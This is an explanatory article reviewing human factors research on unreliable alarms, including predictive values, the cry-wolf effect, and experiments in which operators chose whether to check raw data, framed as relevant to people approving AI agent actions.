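# Cross-checking raw data before responding to unreliable alarms, and what it implies for approving AI agent actions

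## Unreliable alarms and the three ways to respond to them

An alarm system monitors a process or place and signals when a reading leaves its normal range. Smoke detectors, hospital monitors and cockpit warnings all work this way. Sensors are noisy and often measure only a rough sign of the danger, so alarms sometimes go off when nothing is wrong or miss a real problem. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have long asked how people cope with these errors.

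*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes experiments with a simulated chemical plant. The plant fills its product into containers, and each container stops for five seconds at a quality-control station. A green light means that the automatic test found nothing wrong. A red light, with a message that the molecular weight is too high, means that the test has classed the product as faulty. The operator can then follow the alarm and send the container for rework, or do nothing and let it pass. In most versions of the task, the operator can also open a menu, select the container and view a coloured image of the heat distribution inside it, which shows with certainty whether the product is faulty. This check takes about eight seconds, including two for the image to appear, and the operator's other work stops during that time.

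The heat image is an example of raw data, the underlying readings or images that let an operator judge whether an alarm is right. Researchers call any data that serve this purpose alarm validity information. Cross-checking an alarm means consulting the raw data before deciding how to respond. The checking cost is whatever the operator gives up to do this, which here is eight seconds of other work.

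An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. Its software may pause before an action and show an approval request, a prompt where a person must allow or refuse the action. The person can allow it, refuse it, or first read the action details (the exact command, file, recipient or amount). As with alarms, we can ask when people check the details before answering, and whether checking lets them judge the action.

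### How often an alarm is right

At the control station, a red light over a faulty container is a hit, and a green light is a miss. Over a good container, a red light is a false alarm, and a green light is a correct rejection. These terms come from signal detection theory, a framework for decisions under noisy conditions that psychologists first developed for research on perception.

Two rates describe the device itself. The hit rate is the share of faulty containers that set off the red light, and the false alarm rate is the share of good containers that do. Manzey and colleagues gave their system a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.4. This makes it a mediocre detector, with a sensitivity of 1.09, where 0 is pure chance. Sensitivity is the theory's measure of how well a device separates faulty containers from good ones. The system's threshold is fairly lenient, so it shows red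 readily.

An operator who sees a red light has little use for either rate. What matters at that moment is how likely the light is to be right, and for that the counts have to run the other way, starting from the alarms. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of "all is well" signals that are true:

PPV = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

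NPV = correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + misses)

Manzey and colleagues assume that operators learn these two values more or less accurately from experience, but not the hit rate and false alarm rate behind them.

Both values depend on a factor outside the device, the base rate, which is the share of cases in which the critical event is present. Suppose 5 containers in 100 are faulty. The system catches 80% of them, giving 4 hits and 1 miss. It also shows a red light for 40% of the 95 good containers, giving 38 false alarms and 57 correct rejections. The operator sees 42 red lights, of which 4 are true, so the PPV is just under 10%. The green light is right 57 times out of 58.

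A red light from this system is twice as likely over a faulty container as over a good one (0.8 against 0.4), so each red light doubles the odds that the container is faulty, whatever they were before. At a base rate of 5%, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to 2 to 19, so the container is still probably good. A green light cuts the odds to a third of what they were. These changes follow from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

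Manzey and colleagues used this dependence to create their experimental conditions, keeping the alarm system the same and changing only how many containers were faulty. The predictive values below are theirs. The counts follow from the two rates, rounded to whole containers.

| Base rate | Red lights per 100 containers | Of these, true | Green lights per 100 containers | Of these, misses | PPV | NPV |
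|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42 | 4 | 58 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 18% | 47 | 14 | 53 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| 33% | 53 | 26 | 47 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 54% | 62 | 43 | 38 | 11 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 81% | 72 | 65 | 28 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

The same device therefore produces alarms that are nearly always wrong in one plant and nearly always right in another. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation on how people depend on such aids, Schuler (2024) uses the same two rates with a base rate of 40% and calculates a PPV of 0.57 and an NPV of 0.82, which fall between the values in the third and fourth rows.

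When hazards are rare, many alarms are false even with a much better detector. At a base rate of 5%, with the hit rate still at 0.8, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 40% to about 4% for half the red lights to be true. Even 5% is a high base rate. Real hazards are usually rare, as Schuler notes, and experimenters raise their frequency in the laboratory.

Making an alarm less sensitive reduces false alarms but produces more misses, and in many settings a miss is the worse error. Bitan, Meyer and colleagues (2004) report in *Nurses’ reactions to alarms in a neonatal intensive care unit* that manufacturers tend to set hospital monitors to go off at even a small probability of an emergency. In the unit they observed in Beer Sheva, Israel, a single infant's monitor went off almost 17 times an hour on average. They also cite earlier counts from other intensive care units. In one, 8 of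 1,455 alarms pointed to a real danger to the patient. In another, 68% of alarms were false and more than 94% had no clinical significance.

The gap between those last two percentages matters because an alarm can be technically correct and still useless. Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when a computer projects that two aircraft will soon come too close. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 of these alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings for the US Federal Aviation Administration. It estimated that 81–87% of the conflict alerts were "nuisance alerts", meaning they were valid by the system's own rule but gave the controller no useful information. That figure is therefore not strictly a count of false alarms, and one can't read a PPV directly from it.

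### Compliance, reliance and the cry-wolf effect

People can depend on an alarm system in two ways. Compliance is taking the action an alarm signals, such as reworking a container when the light is red. Complying without a cross-check is blind compliance. Reliance is staying passive while no alarm sounds, such as letting a container pass when the light is green. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, tentatively proposed compliance and reliance as two dimensions of people's trust in a warning system. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, instead treated them as two forms of response.

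Compliance and reliance are worth distinguishing because one can be justified when the other is not. Compliance makes sense to the extent that the PPV is high, and reliance to the extent that the NPV is high. In the top row of the table, an operator has good reason to doubt the red light and almost none to doubt the green one; in the bottom row, the reverse is true. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, point out that compliance and reliance move in opposite directions as the device's threshold shifts, so making a device more sensitive to danger increases reliance but reduces compliance.

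It is less settled whether compliance and reliance are also separate in people's minds. On Meyer's account, false alarms should damage only compliance and misses should damage only reliance. Schuler reviews experiments on both sides. In a 2007 study by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, an aid whose only errors were misses changed reliance, as expected, but an aid whose only errors were false alarms changed both. Manzey and colleagues saw no obvious effect of false alarms on reliance, though they admit they had not designed their experiments to detect one.

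When false alarms pile up, people respond to later alarms more slowly or less often. This is called the cry-wolf effect, or sometimes the false alarm effect, and alarm researchers usually trace the idea to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz and his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). In a survey of Canadian anaesthetists that Bitan and colleagues cite, 57% said that they had deliberately switched off auditory alarms because too many were false. People who stop listening to alarms also miss the true ones.

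A low response rate doesn't necessarily show a cry-wolf effect. In the air traffic data, controllers made no response to 62% of the conflict alerts at centres that handle aircraft between airports, but none of those alerts involved an operational error. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they had acted *before* the alert in 67% of cases. They had been watching the radar screen and already knew about the conflict.

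The nurses in Beer Sheva treated an infant within a minute of an alarm only about 10% of the time, and Bitan and colleagues found no overall increase in treatment compared with any other minute. But many alarms lasted less than five seconds, and treatment became about twice as likely after the longer ones. The researchers note that some of this increase could come from sicker infants, who have more alarms and need more care anyway. They think experienced nurses notice an alarm, judge how urgent it is and fit it into the work already under way. We cannot tell from a record of unanswered alarms whether a nurse had stopped listening or had glanced across the room and seen a healthy baby.

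### Alarms with and without raw data

Controllers and nurses can work like this because they have information besides the alarm. On some US radar displays, the letters "CA" appear in red in the block of text beside each aircraft in a possible conflict, next to its altitude and the other figures a controller needs. Under the official procedure, which Allendoerfer and colleagues quote, controllers are supposed to "evaluate the reason for the alert without delay" and then act.

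Pilots follow a different rule for the cockpit's collision-avoidance system. In the most serious situations, it gives a spoken command such as "Climb! Climb!" Training and procedures specify in advance when the pilot must comply, presumably because there may be no time for anything else.

In other cases there is no raw data to check. Manzey and colleagues give the examples of a remote smoke detector and a warning of ice in flight. The detector's remoteness matters because someone who hears a smoke alarm at home can walk into the kitchen and find the burnt toast, while someone who gets the same alarm on a phone two hundred kilometres away can only guess. A camera in the kitchen would let that person check too. Access to raw data therefore depends on the situation rather than the alarm, and a designer can often add it. Schuler lists a photo, a video feed and a walk over to the site as possible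 forms of access. These differ greatly in how much time and effort they take and in how much they resolve, and few are as conclusive as the heat image in the simulated plant.

### Deciding in two stages

Without raw data, an operator can either act on an alarm or ignore it. Some people respond to nearly every alarm or to almost none (extreme responding), while others respond to roughly the share of alarms they believe to be true (probability matching). Raw data add a third option, checking the alarm before responding, so the operator must also decide whether the check is worth making.

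Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008) argued in *The Complexity of Signal Detection* that traditional signal detection theory gives an incomplete picture of real air traffic control rooms, where controllers sometimes act independently of an alert and sometimes wait for more information before responding to it. Drawing on that work, Manzey and colleagues describe the decision about how to respond as having two stages.

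The operator first considers the alarm alone. If past alarms of this kind were nearly always true, the operator complies, and if they were nearly always false, the operator ignores this one too. Both decisions are quick and made without looking at the raw data. Only when the alarm's record is too mixed to decide the case does the operator take the slower step of checking the raw data and choosing a response based on them.

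An alarm with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.1 leaves an operator in as little doubt as one with a PPV of 0.9, since guessing that the first is false or that the second is true will be right nine times in ten. If doubt drives people to check the raw data, they should check most at a PPV of 0.5 and about equally seldom at the two extremes. Manzey and colleagues predicted this pattern before they ran their experiments. The prediction assumes that a missed fault and a needless rework are equally bad. The scoring in their task treated them that way, but a nurse or a controller would not, and an operator who dreads a miss has a reason to check the raw data even when the alarm is very probably false.

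## Responses when the alarm cannot be checked

An operator without raw data cannot tell a true alarm from a false one. The operator knows only how often past alarms were right and can choose only how many future alarms to answer. Probability matching and extreme responding are two ways to make that choice, and they lead to different numbers of correct decisions.

### What each strategy earns

Suppose a share p of alarms is true (so p is the PPV) and the operator responds to a share q of them, picked blindly. Responding is correct when the alarm is true, which accounts for q × p of all alarms. Ignoring is correct when the alarm is false, which accounts for (1 − q) × (1 − p). Together:

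share correct = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Someone who matches sets q equal to p and gets p² + (1 − p)². Someone who responds to every alarm gets p, and someone who ignores every alarm gets 1 − p, so the better of these two strategies gets the larger of p and 1 − p.

| PPV | Correct when matching | Correct at the better extreme | Better extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | ignore all |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.70 | ignore all |
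| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.70 | respond to all |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 | respond to all |

At a PPV of 0.7, a person who matches their response rate to the PPV ignores 30% of the alarms, and 70% of the alarms they ignore are true. Answering one more alarm always improves the expected score when the PPV is above 0.5 and always worsens it when the PPV is below 0.5, so the best strategy is to answer every alarm in the first case and none in the second. The loss from matching is greatest at PPVs of 0.25 and 0.75, where it reaches 12.5 percentage points. There is no loss at 0.5, because every strategy is right half the time.

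These figures assume that a miss and a needless response are equally harmful. If a miss does harm M and a needless response does harm F, responding to everything is better whenever the PPV exceeds F ÷ (F + M). When a miss is nine times as harmful, the break-even point drops from 0.5 to 0.1. Unequal harms can change which extreme is better, but a mixture still can't beat the better extreme unless the operator has some clue about which alarms are true, and that clue would be a form of raw data.

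### Early experiments on response rates and response times

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms combined green, yellow or red lights with aircraft cockpit sounds of low, medium or high urgency. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms they expected, and about 10% responded to all or none. If both kinds of error count equally, matching loses the most accuracy when 25% or 75% of alarms are true. At those rates, a student who matched perfectly would average one fewer correct decision per eight alarms than a student who never responded at 25% or always responded at 75%.

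*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993) is a dissertation with the same number of students and the same main result. It found that, besides the share of true alarms, the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task modestly changed how often people responded.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people respond to warnings. Participants also did a background tracking task, and bonuses and penalties rewarded both accurate tracking and fast responses to warnings. Response times were short when the PPV was high and mostly long when it was low. At middle-to-low PPVs, they split into a fast cluster and a slow one, so an average would have described few actual responses. According to a summary by Manzey and colleagues, most responses were quick at PPVs of 0.39 and above, and they clearly slowed at 0.25, the lowest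 value tested.

Getty and colleagues judged these strategies essentially optimal for the payoffs. Delaying the response to a warning that is probably false protects the tracking score and does harm only in the minority of cases where the warning is true. This evidence suggests that people adapt sensibly to a poor alarm, but most of the students in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues settled on a strategy that led to fewer correct decisions. We need individual results over a wide range of PPVs, from people who know the exact penalty for each error, to see which description fits better.

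### The plant simulation as an experiment

Manzey and colleagues designed their simulated plant so that time spent on alarms leaves less time for other work. While containers pass through the control station, the operator also has to keep the plant supplied with chemicals. The screen shows how much of a chemical the plant has and how much it needs. The operator has 15 seconds to work out the difference, type it in and click to order. The next request appears three seconds later, or immediately if the operator clicks for it, so a fast worker can fit in more orders.

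The simulation also has a coolant task, in which the operator opens and closes valves in a fixed order to refill pairs of tanks. One round takes at least 40 seconds. The researchers first added this task in their fourth experiment, to increase the workload.

A container arrives every eight to ten seconds. To send it for rework, participants click a button and then the only item in a menu. They gain two points for a correct decision about a container and lose two for a missed fault or a needless rework. They also gain 1.5 points for a correct order of chemicals and, in the fourth experiment, 7.5 for a completed round of coolant. Participants knew these values, which the researchers chose to make the tasks equally important. In experiment 1, people received €7 for taking part and up to €8 more depending on their points.

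Participants first practised each task for two minutes. They then judged 100 containers with no other work to do, and a buzzer in their headphones sounded after every wrong decision. Afterwards they estimated how many hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections there had been, and the researchers showed them the true numbers. The researchers gave participants both experience and a description of the alarm's reliability because people can judge odds differently depending on which they have.

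The two measured blocks had 100 containers each, lasted about 13 minutes and had no buzzer. True and false alarms came in random order, so participants were very unlikely to find a pattern to exploit. Each participant worked with only one of the five PPVs (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9).

At a PPV of 0.3, a block contains about 47 red lights. Ignoring all of them earns about 38 points on average, matching earns about 15, and complying with all of them loses about 38. The 23-point difference between ignoring and matching equals the points from about 15 correct orders.

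### Who answered the alarms in experiment 1

The 56 students in experiment 1 had no access to the heat image. In the second block, they responded to about 16% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and to nearly all of them at 0.7 and 0.9. Their response rate rose sharply between 0.5 and 0.7. Up to a PPV of 0.5, their average response rates were so close to the PPV that they appear to have been matching.

The individual results are quite different. Manzey and colleagues counted people as extreme responders if they ignored at least 90% of the alarms or complied with at least 90%, and called everything else a mixed strategy. Some of the counts in the table below are theirs, and the rest follow from the group sizes and statistical tests they report.

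| PPV | People | Ignored nearly all | Mixed | Complied with nearly all | Mean response rate of the mixed responders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | – |

Of the 35 people with a PPV of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 used a mixed strategy, and three complied with every alarm. Averaging their responses can produce a rate that looks like matching, as in the row for 0.3. Five of the eleven people in that group ignored nearly all alarms, five answered nearly half (0.47), and one answered all of them. If the first five answered none, the group average is (5 × 0.47 + 1) ÷ 11, or 0.30, which equals the PPV. At a PPV of 0.1, the one person who complied with every alarm accounts for about half of the group's 16% response rate.

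Even the people with a mixed strategy mostly didn't match their response rate to the PPV. They responded to more alarms than that, and the difference was clear at PPVs of 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.3 it wasn't statistically significant, but with only five people, a test has little power to distinguish a response rate of 0.47 from 0.30. Manzey and colleagues think these participants were reluctant to simply ignore alarms and looked for a compromise between doing well overall and taking alarms seriously.

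The person who complied with every alarm at a PPV of 0.1 is harder to explain. That strategy loses about 67 points per block, while ignoring the alarms would have earned about 67. The difference of about 134 points is more than the roughly 112 points a typical participant in the three low-PPV groups made from ordering chemicals. Perhaps this person took a red light as an instruction, or cared more about faulty products than the bonus.

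The number of people who behaved irrationally depends on whether one counts the seven mixed responders in the group with a PPV of 0.5. Manzey and colleagues include them among those who did not choose the rational strategy. But at 0.5 a mixture produces as many correct decisions as either extreme, and the only loss is the time spent clicking. The groups with PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3 provide a better test, and 12 of the 23 people in them chose the better extreme.

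Extreme responding was still far more common here than the 10% that Bliss and colleagues reported, at 17 of 34 people in the three groups between 0.1 and 0.9. This count excludes the groups at 0.1 and 0.9 because someone who matches perfectly at 0.9, for example, responds to 90% of alarms and so counts as extreme. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since a person who responds to 95% of alarms is extreme by the 90% rule but not by an all-or-none rule. The thorough training may also have helped people find the better strategy. The 10% figure may also have been low for this kind of task, since Bliss found up to 52% extreme responders when people had no way to check, in a 2003 review of his own studies that Manzey and colleagues cite.

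People in the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less sent more correct orders than people in the two groups with higher PPVs, which the researchers attribute to the time saved by ignoring alarms. But part of the difference could be because the plants with higher PPVs also had more red lights (62 and 72 per 100 containers, against 42 to 53), so people there had more alarms to deal with.

The same calculation applies to green lights, using the NPV. In the three groups where the NPV was 0.86 or higher, everyone let nearly all the containers with a green light pass. In the group with an NPV of 0.41, a green light was wrong 59% of the time, so reworking every container with a green light would have been the better choice. Only two of the ten people in that group came close, reworking more than 90% of them.

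People respond less predictably to an alarm's record of reliability when they have other information. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watching road scenes ignored the warning sounds whether their reliability was high or low. Drivers can see the road, so they need the alarm's record much less than someone whose only information is a red light.

### Trust or calculation

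Many theories of automation assume that reliability affects people through trust, so that false alarms reduce trust and people who lose it stop complying. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, tested this assumption in the plant simulation without raw data. Their 56 participants are almost certainly the same people as in experiment 1, since the mean age and the split of men and women are identical, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

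The researchers calculated each person's perceived PPV from the estimates they made after training, and asked them to mark their trust in the alarms on a 20-centimetre line. The share of alarms people answered had a correlation of 0.65 with perceived PPV but only 0.35 with trust (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A mediation analysis, which tests whether one factor affects another through a third, found no sign that perceived PPV affected responses through trust. The researchers concluded that participants had worked out which strategy worked best.

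Trust ratings were lowest at a PPV of 0.5 and higher on either side of it, especially for the more reliable alarms. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people were mainly rating how predictable the alarm was. An alarm that is wrong nine times in ten is quite predictable, so someone can "trust" it in this sense and still ignore it. If the ratings measured predictability, they could hardly have explained compliance. The researchers acknowledge that a single scale can't separate different kinds of trust.

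If this was experiment 1, the participants saw the true figures right after giving their estimates, so they no longer had to depend on those estimates when they responded. The estimates were somewhat too high at a PPV of 0.1 and too low at 0.7 and 0.9. They correlated strongly with behaviour, but this may be partly because the true PPV influenced both.

Chancey (2013) notes in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* that several recent studies had also failed to find the expected effect of trust, and concludes that other variables may predict responses better. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, which reports an experiment with 88 people on a simulated flight task, proposes that trust can affect responses only when the operator has a clear choice and something is at risk. In the simulated plant, a wrong decision lost participants only two points towards a bonus of at most €8, so trust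 may well matter more when an error could injure someone.

Calculation doesn't fully explain the responses either, since 11 of the 23 people at PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3 didn't use the strategy with the highest payoff. Still, the results suggest that encouraging operators to trust a poor alarm would achieve little if they already know its record. Improving the PPV or changing the consequences of each error seems more promising.

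### Automating or mandating the response

For alarms that operators can't check, Manzey and colleagues recommend automating the response if a PPV above 0.5 is technically feasible, because people comply with nearly all such alarms anyway. If the PPV is lower and a miss would be far worse than a false alarm, as in a power plant or an aircraft, they recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm. They also mention graded alarms, which indicate how likely the danger is.

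The case for automation assumes that a needless response costs as much as a miss, as it did in their experiment. If a needless response costs four times as much, for instance because it shuts down a production line, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only when the PPV exceeds 0.8. It is also less certain that people would comply anyway outside the laboratory. Manzey and colleagues point out that a real response usually takes much more work than clicking a rework button, so their experiment may overstate compliance at high PPVs.

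An automated response also has to adapt to changes in the base rate. The alarm in the simulation has a PPV of 0.7 when 54% of containers are faulty. Out of every 100 containers, automatic rework then catches about 43 faulty ones but also reworks about 18 good ones. If the plant improves and only 18% are faulty, the PPV of the same alarm falls to 0.3, so most of the containers it sends for rework are good. Because no operator is making the decision, someone else has to notice the change.

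Requiring a response to every alarm makes sense when a miss is much worse than a needless response. The break-even formula puts the threshold at nine times as bad when the PPV is 0.1. In the intensive care unit where 8 of 1,455 alarms pointed to a real danger, the threshold would be about 180 times as bad.

People do not always respond to an alarm as prescribed. Manzey and colleagues give the cockpit's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) as an example of an alarm with a prescribed response. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data from nine million flight hours to study how pilots respond to its commands, called resolution advisories. They classified only 38% of the advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still flying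 almost a third of them incorrectly. The underlying report from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), also concludes that pilots often do not fly the advisories correctly.

FlightGlobal reports that about half the pilots told to climb or descend did not reach the required vertical speed, but this could reflect skill or hesitation rather than a decision to ignore the command. Compliance rates also depend heavily on how strictly compliance is measured. In test runs by Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of the runs.

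TCAS is also not a pure case of an alarm that people can't check, since a pilot may see the other aircraft or hear from a controller. And without a comparison group of pilots who are free to choose whether to comply, we can't tell how much the rule improves compliance. But the radar data show that a binding rule is not enough to ensure a prompt and correct response. Training may help. Pritchett and Fleming found their training programme effective, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

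Aviation has also tried automating the response. 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to fly the required climb or descent automatically, partly because it feared pilots would react too slowly or wrongly. When Pritchett and Fleming tested an automatic response, it increased the share of runs with full compliance. But compliance became much worse in crossing climbs, where an aircraft has to climb through the altitude of the one it is avoiding.

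## How access to raw data changes the response

Participants in experiment 1 had no way to tell which alarms were true. For experiment 2, Manzey and colleagues recruited 80 students and gave them the same simulated plant, but this time participants could look inside a container before deciding what to do with it.

### The check button

The main screen now had a "check" button as well as a "rework" button. Clicking "check" opened the menu that led, after a two-second delay, to the heat image, which was always correct. Participants could look at the image for as long as they liked, then had to click "rework" or "continue" to close the check.

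Each check took about eight seconds that participants could otherwise have spent ordering chemicals. If participants clicked neither "check" nor "rework" within five seconds of an alarm, the container passed through unchanged.

Sixteen people worked at each of the five PPVs. The training, the two blocks of 100 containers and the points for each decision were the same as before, but the maximum bonus rose from €8 to €15.

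### Checking at low and high PPVs

Checking was the most common response in all four groups with PPVs from 0.1 to 0.7, with no significant difference between them. It became clearly less common only at 0.9. Manzey and colleagues had predicted that checking would peak at a PPV of 0.5 and decline on both sides, but it declined only on the upper side, where people blindly complied with more alarms as the PPV rose.

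The results differ most from experiment 1 at the lowest PPVs. Of the 23 people who worked at a PPV of 0.1 or 0.3 without a check button, 12 ignored at least 90% of the alarms. Of the 32 people who had the button at those PPVs, none ignored that many, and only two ignored more than half. At a PPV of 0.1, nine checks out of ten revealed a good container, but people kept checking, at least for the 26 minutes or so that the two blocks lasted. Across all five groups, participants ignored fewer alarms in the second block than in the first.

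At a PPV of 0.9, when nine in ten alarms were right, blind compliance was the most common response. In the second block, 5 of the 16 people complied blindly with nearly every alarm. The other 11 did so with between 23% and 82% of alarms, so some people still checked fairly often. The average rate of blind compliance across the group was therefore between 44% and 88%.

The results don't fit well with the two-stage account, in which an operator checks the raw data only if the alarm's record is too mixed to decide the response. At a PPV of 0.1 the record isn't mixed, since most of the alarms are false. The results make more sense if people who saw a red light mostly chose between complying and checking, and hardly considered ignoring it without checking. Complying without checking is wrong 90% of the time at a PPV of 0.1, half the time at 0.5 and 10% of the time at 0.9, so someone choosing between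 those two responses has less reason to check as the PPV rises.

### Correct decisions and completed orders

Access to the heat image let people make many more correct decisions about alarms than they could have made without it, except at the highest PPV. The middle column below shows the average result of the better extreme strategy, which is the best possible without checking.

| PPV | Best average result without checking | Correct decisions in experiment 2 |
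|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 95% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 87% |

People with the least reliable alarms made the most correct decisions. Manzey and colleagues call this result somewhat paradoxical and attribute it to how carefully people treated alarms they didn't trust.

The group at 0.9 made the wrong decision on 13% of alarms, slightly worse than the 10% they would have gotten wrong by complying with every alarm. Every check led to a correct decision, so to reach 13%, people must have left at least 4% of the alarms unanswered without checking them. About nine in ten of those alarms would have been true.

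Timing may explain some of the difference in accuracy between the groups. A new container arrived every eight to ten seconds and stayed for five, so an eight-second check could run into the next one. At a PPV of 0.9, the next container usually had a red light too, and the light was usually right. At 0.1, missing a container during a check did little harm because most alarms were false. The difference may therefore partly reflect how much an unanswered alarm matters at each PPV, rather than how careful people were.

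Checking took time away from ordering chemicals. In the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less, people sent an average of 60.5 correct orders per block, compared with 74.7 in experiment 1, a drop of about a fifth. People with poor alarms had sent more orders than the other groups in experiment 1, but now the number of orders didn't differ significantly between groups. Manzey and colleagues call the checking at very low PPVs "over-checking" because it takes effort that could go into other work.

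The comparison of orders isn't clean, because the two experiments had different participants and the larger bonus in experiment 2 could have changed how hard people worked. But a larger bonus is unlikely to have made people send fewer orders, and one would expect dozens of eight-second interruptions to reduce the number they sent.

### Checking when all seems well

Participants could also check containers with a green light. The group with an NPV of 0.98 almost never did, while the group with an NPV of 0.93 checked about 40% of them. In experiment 1, where participants could not check, everyone at both NPVs let nearly all of these containers pass.

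The difference between those two NPVs is small in absolute terms. Per 100 containers, misses rise from about one to about four, while checks on green lights rise from almost none to about 21. Familiarity with the check menu doesn't explain the increase in checks, since both groups already used the menu for most red lights.

A further fall in NPV from 0.93 to 0.86 doubled the risk of a miss, from 7% to 14%, but did not detectably change how often people let green lights pass. The share they let pass dropped again at 0.72 and 0.41. Perhaps people reacted mainly to whether misses happened regularly, and only loosely to how many there were. At an NPV of 0.98, with about one miss among 58 green lights, a person could reasonably treat green as safe.

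Manzey and colleagues suggest that even very few misses can reduce reliance, possibly more than false alarms reduce compliance. But their conditions don't allow a fair comparison, because the highest NPV was 0.98 and the highest PPV was only 0.9. People might also have stopped checking red lights if the alarm had been right 98% of the time. At a PPV of 0.9, they may have checked red lights about as often as the other group checked green lights at an NPV of 0.93.

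Almost nobody reworked a container with a green light without checking it first, even at an NPV of 0.41, when most containers with a green light needed reworking.

### Why people check before they ignore an alarm

Complying blindly with an alarm carries a 10% risk of a needless rework when the PPV is 0.9, and ignoring one carries a 10% risk of a miss when the PPV is 0.1. Either mistake lost two points, but people often risked a needless rework and hardly ever risked a miss.

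They probably understood the odds. Most people at a PPV of 0.1 in experiment 1 ignored nearly every alarm, so many people will accept this risk when they can't check. Saving effort doesn't explain the difference either, since ignoring an alarm takes no clicks and reworking a container takes two.

A preference for certainty could explain some of the checking. According to *Measuring the Zero-Risk Bias*, people tend to overvalue options that remove a risk completely, even if the outcome is worse, though the size of this bias varies a lot between studies. But the heat image removes all risk at every PPV, so a preference for certainty should produce as much checking at 0.9 as at 0.1.

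Manzey and colleagues think the setting may have played a part. People who had just read that they were operators in a chemical plant may have felt that a miss was worse than a needless rework, regardless of the scoring. Günzler and Manzey (2013) tested this idea in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, using a low-risk monitoring task and a neutrally named "assistant system". The system's cues were correct 90% of the time for one group and 10% of the time for the other. People with the poor assistant put a lot of effort into checking its cues, while people with the good one did not. This pattern was almost exactly the same as in an earlier study with a riskier task and an "alarm system", so the asymmetry does not seem to require a dangerous setting or the word "alarm".

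Günzler and Manzey interpret this as a general commission bias. On this view, people more easily accept a mistake they made by following an aid's suggestion than one they made by going against it. Manzey and colleagues compare it to the "action bias" that other researchers described in goalkeepers facing penalty kicks.

But people can dislike missing things even when little is at stake, and this would also make them check before ignoring a cue. To separate the two explanations, we need cues that advise doing nothing. If people prefer to follow an aid, they should check "target" and "no target" cues equally often when both are equally reliable, whereas if they particularly want to avoid misses, they should check the "no target" cues more.

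In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification of alerts*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) showed 72 students a blurry picture of nine digits for one second, along with a cue about whether it contained a 3. The students could answer straight away or give up two points to see the picture for another three seconds. They gained ten points for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one. Half the conditions presented the task as cancer screening with an alarm system, and the other half as sorting tissue into types A and B with a decision aid.

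In one version of the system, the "target" and "no target" cues were equally reliable, with a PPV and NPV of 0.8. Students still re-checked the "no target" cues more often, which suggests that they were trying to avoid misses. They did this in the tissue-sorting task too, where in principle neither answer is a miss. Wiczorek and Meyer think the pictures may be responsible, because students were still looking for a 3 whatever the task was called.

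The pictures also make the cancer-screening result harder to interpret. Students who hadn't spotted a 3 in the first second couldn't be sure it wasn't there, whereas spotting one made a second look unnecessary. They may therefore have re-checked "no target" cues because they were less certain of what they had seen, rather than because they feared a miss. This problem doesn't arise in the chemical plant, where participants can't see a container's contents until they check.

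Perceived danger made some difference. Students re-checked more often overall when the task was cancer screening, but almost all of the increase came from the system that was prone to false alarms (PPV 0.6, NPV 0.8). That system led to the most re-checking of the three in the cancer task and the least in the tissue task. The framing made no clear difference with the other two systems, and Wiczorek and Meyer say it is unclear why.

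Schuler also combined results from several experiments and found that checking fell more steeply as the NPV rose than as the PPV rose. This would be expected if people are especially keen to avoid misses, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08) and could plausibly be due to chance.

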